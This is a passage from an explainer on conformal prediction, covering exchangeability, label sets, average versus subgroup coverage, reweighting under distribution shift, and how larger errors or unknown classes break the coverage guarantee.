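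The argument requires the data to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of the held-out examples and the new one is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition. When the data are exchangeable, the intervals are valid even if the model is inaccurate or its errors aren't Gaussian, but a poor model produces wide intervals.

In classification, conformal prediction returns a set of labels. If the held-out data give a threshold of 0.15, an image with class probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 receives the first two labels. The lung cancer system described earlier used such sets.

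The guarantee applies to coverage averaged over all inputs. Suppose 80% of houses are ordinary and 20% are unusual, and the intervals have 95% coverage for the ordinary houses and 70% for the unusual ones. Overall coverage is then 90%, as guaranteed. If the model is used in a town where half the houses are unusual, coverage falls to 82.5%, even though the held-out data included both types.

Reweighting the held-out data can correct for this kind of shift. Each unusual house would count 2.5 times and each ordinary one 0.625 times, to match the new proportions. In 2019 Tibshirani and colleagues proved that such weights restore the guarantee if the weights are known and only the distribution of inputs has changed. Users usually have to estimate the weights, and reweighting cannot help with types of input that are missing from the held-out data.

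Shift can also make the errors larger. If the errors are Gaussian and their standard deviation doubles, intervals set for 90% coverage contain the true value only 59% of the time. A common variant divides each error by the model's predicted standard deviation before ranking, so that intervals are wider where the model is less certain. Under the same shift, this variant would keep its 90% coverage if the predicted standard deviation also doubled, but would still fall to 59% if it didn't change.

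For an image from an unknown class, no set of known labels contains the right answer, and coverage is zero whatever the threshold.
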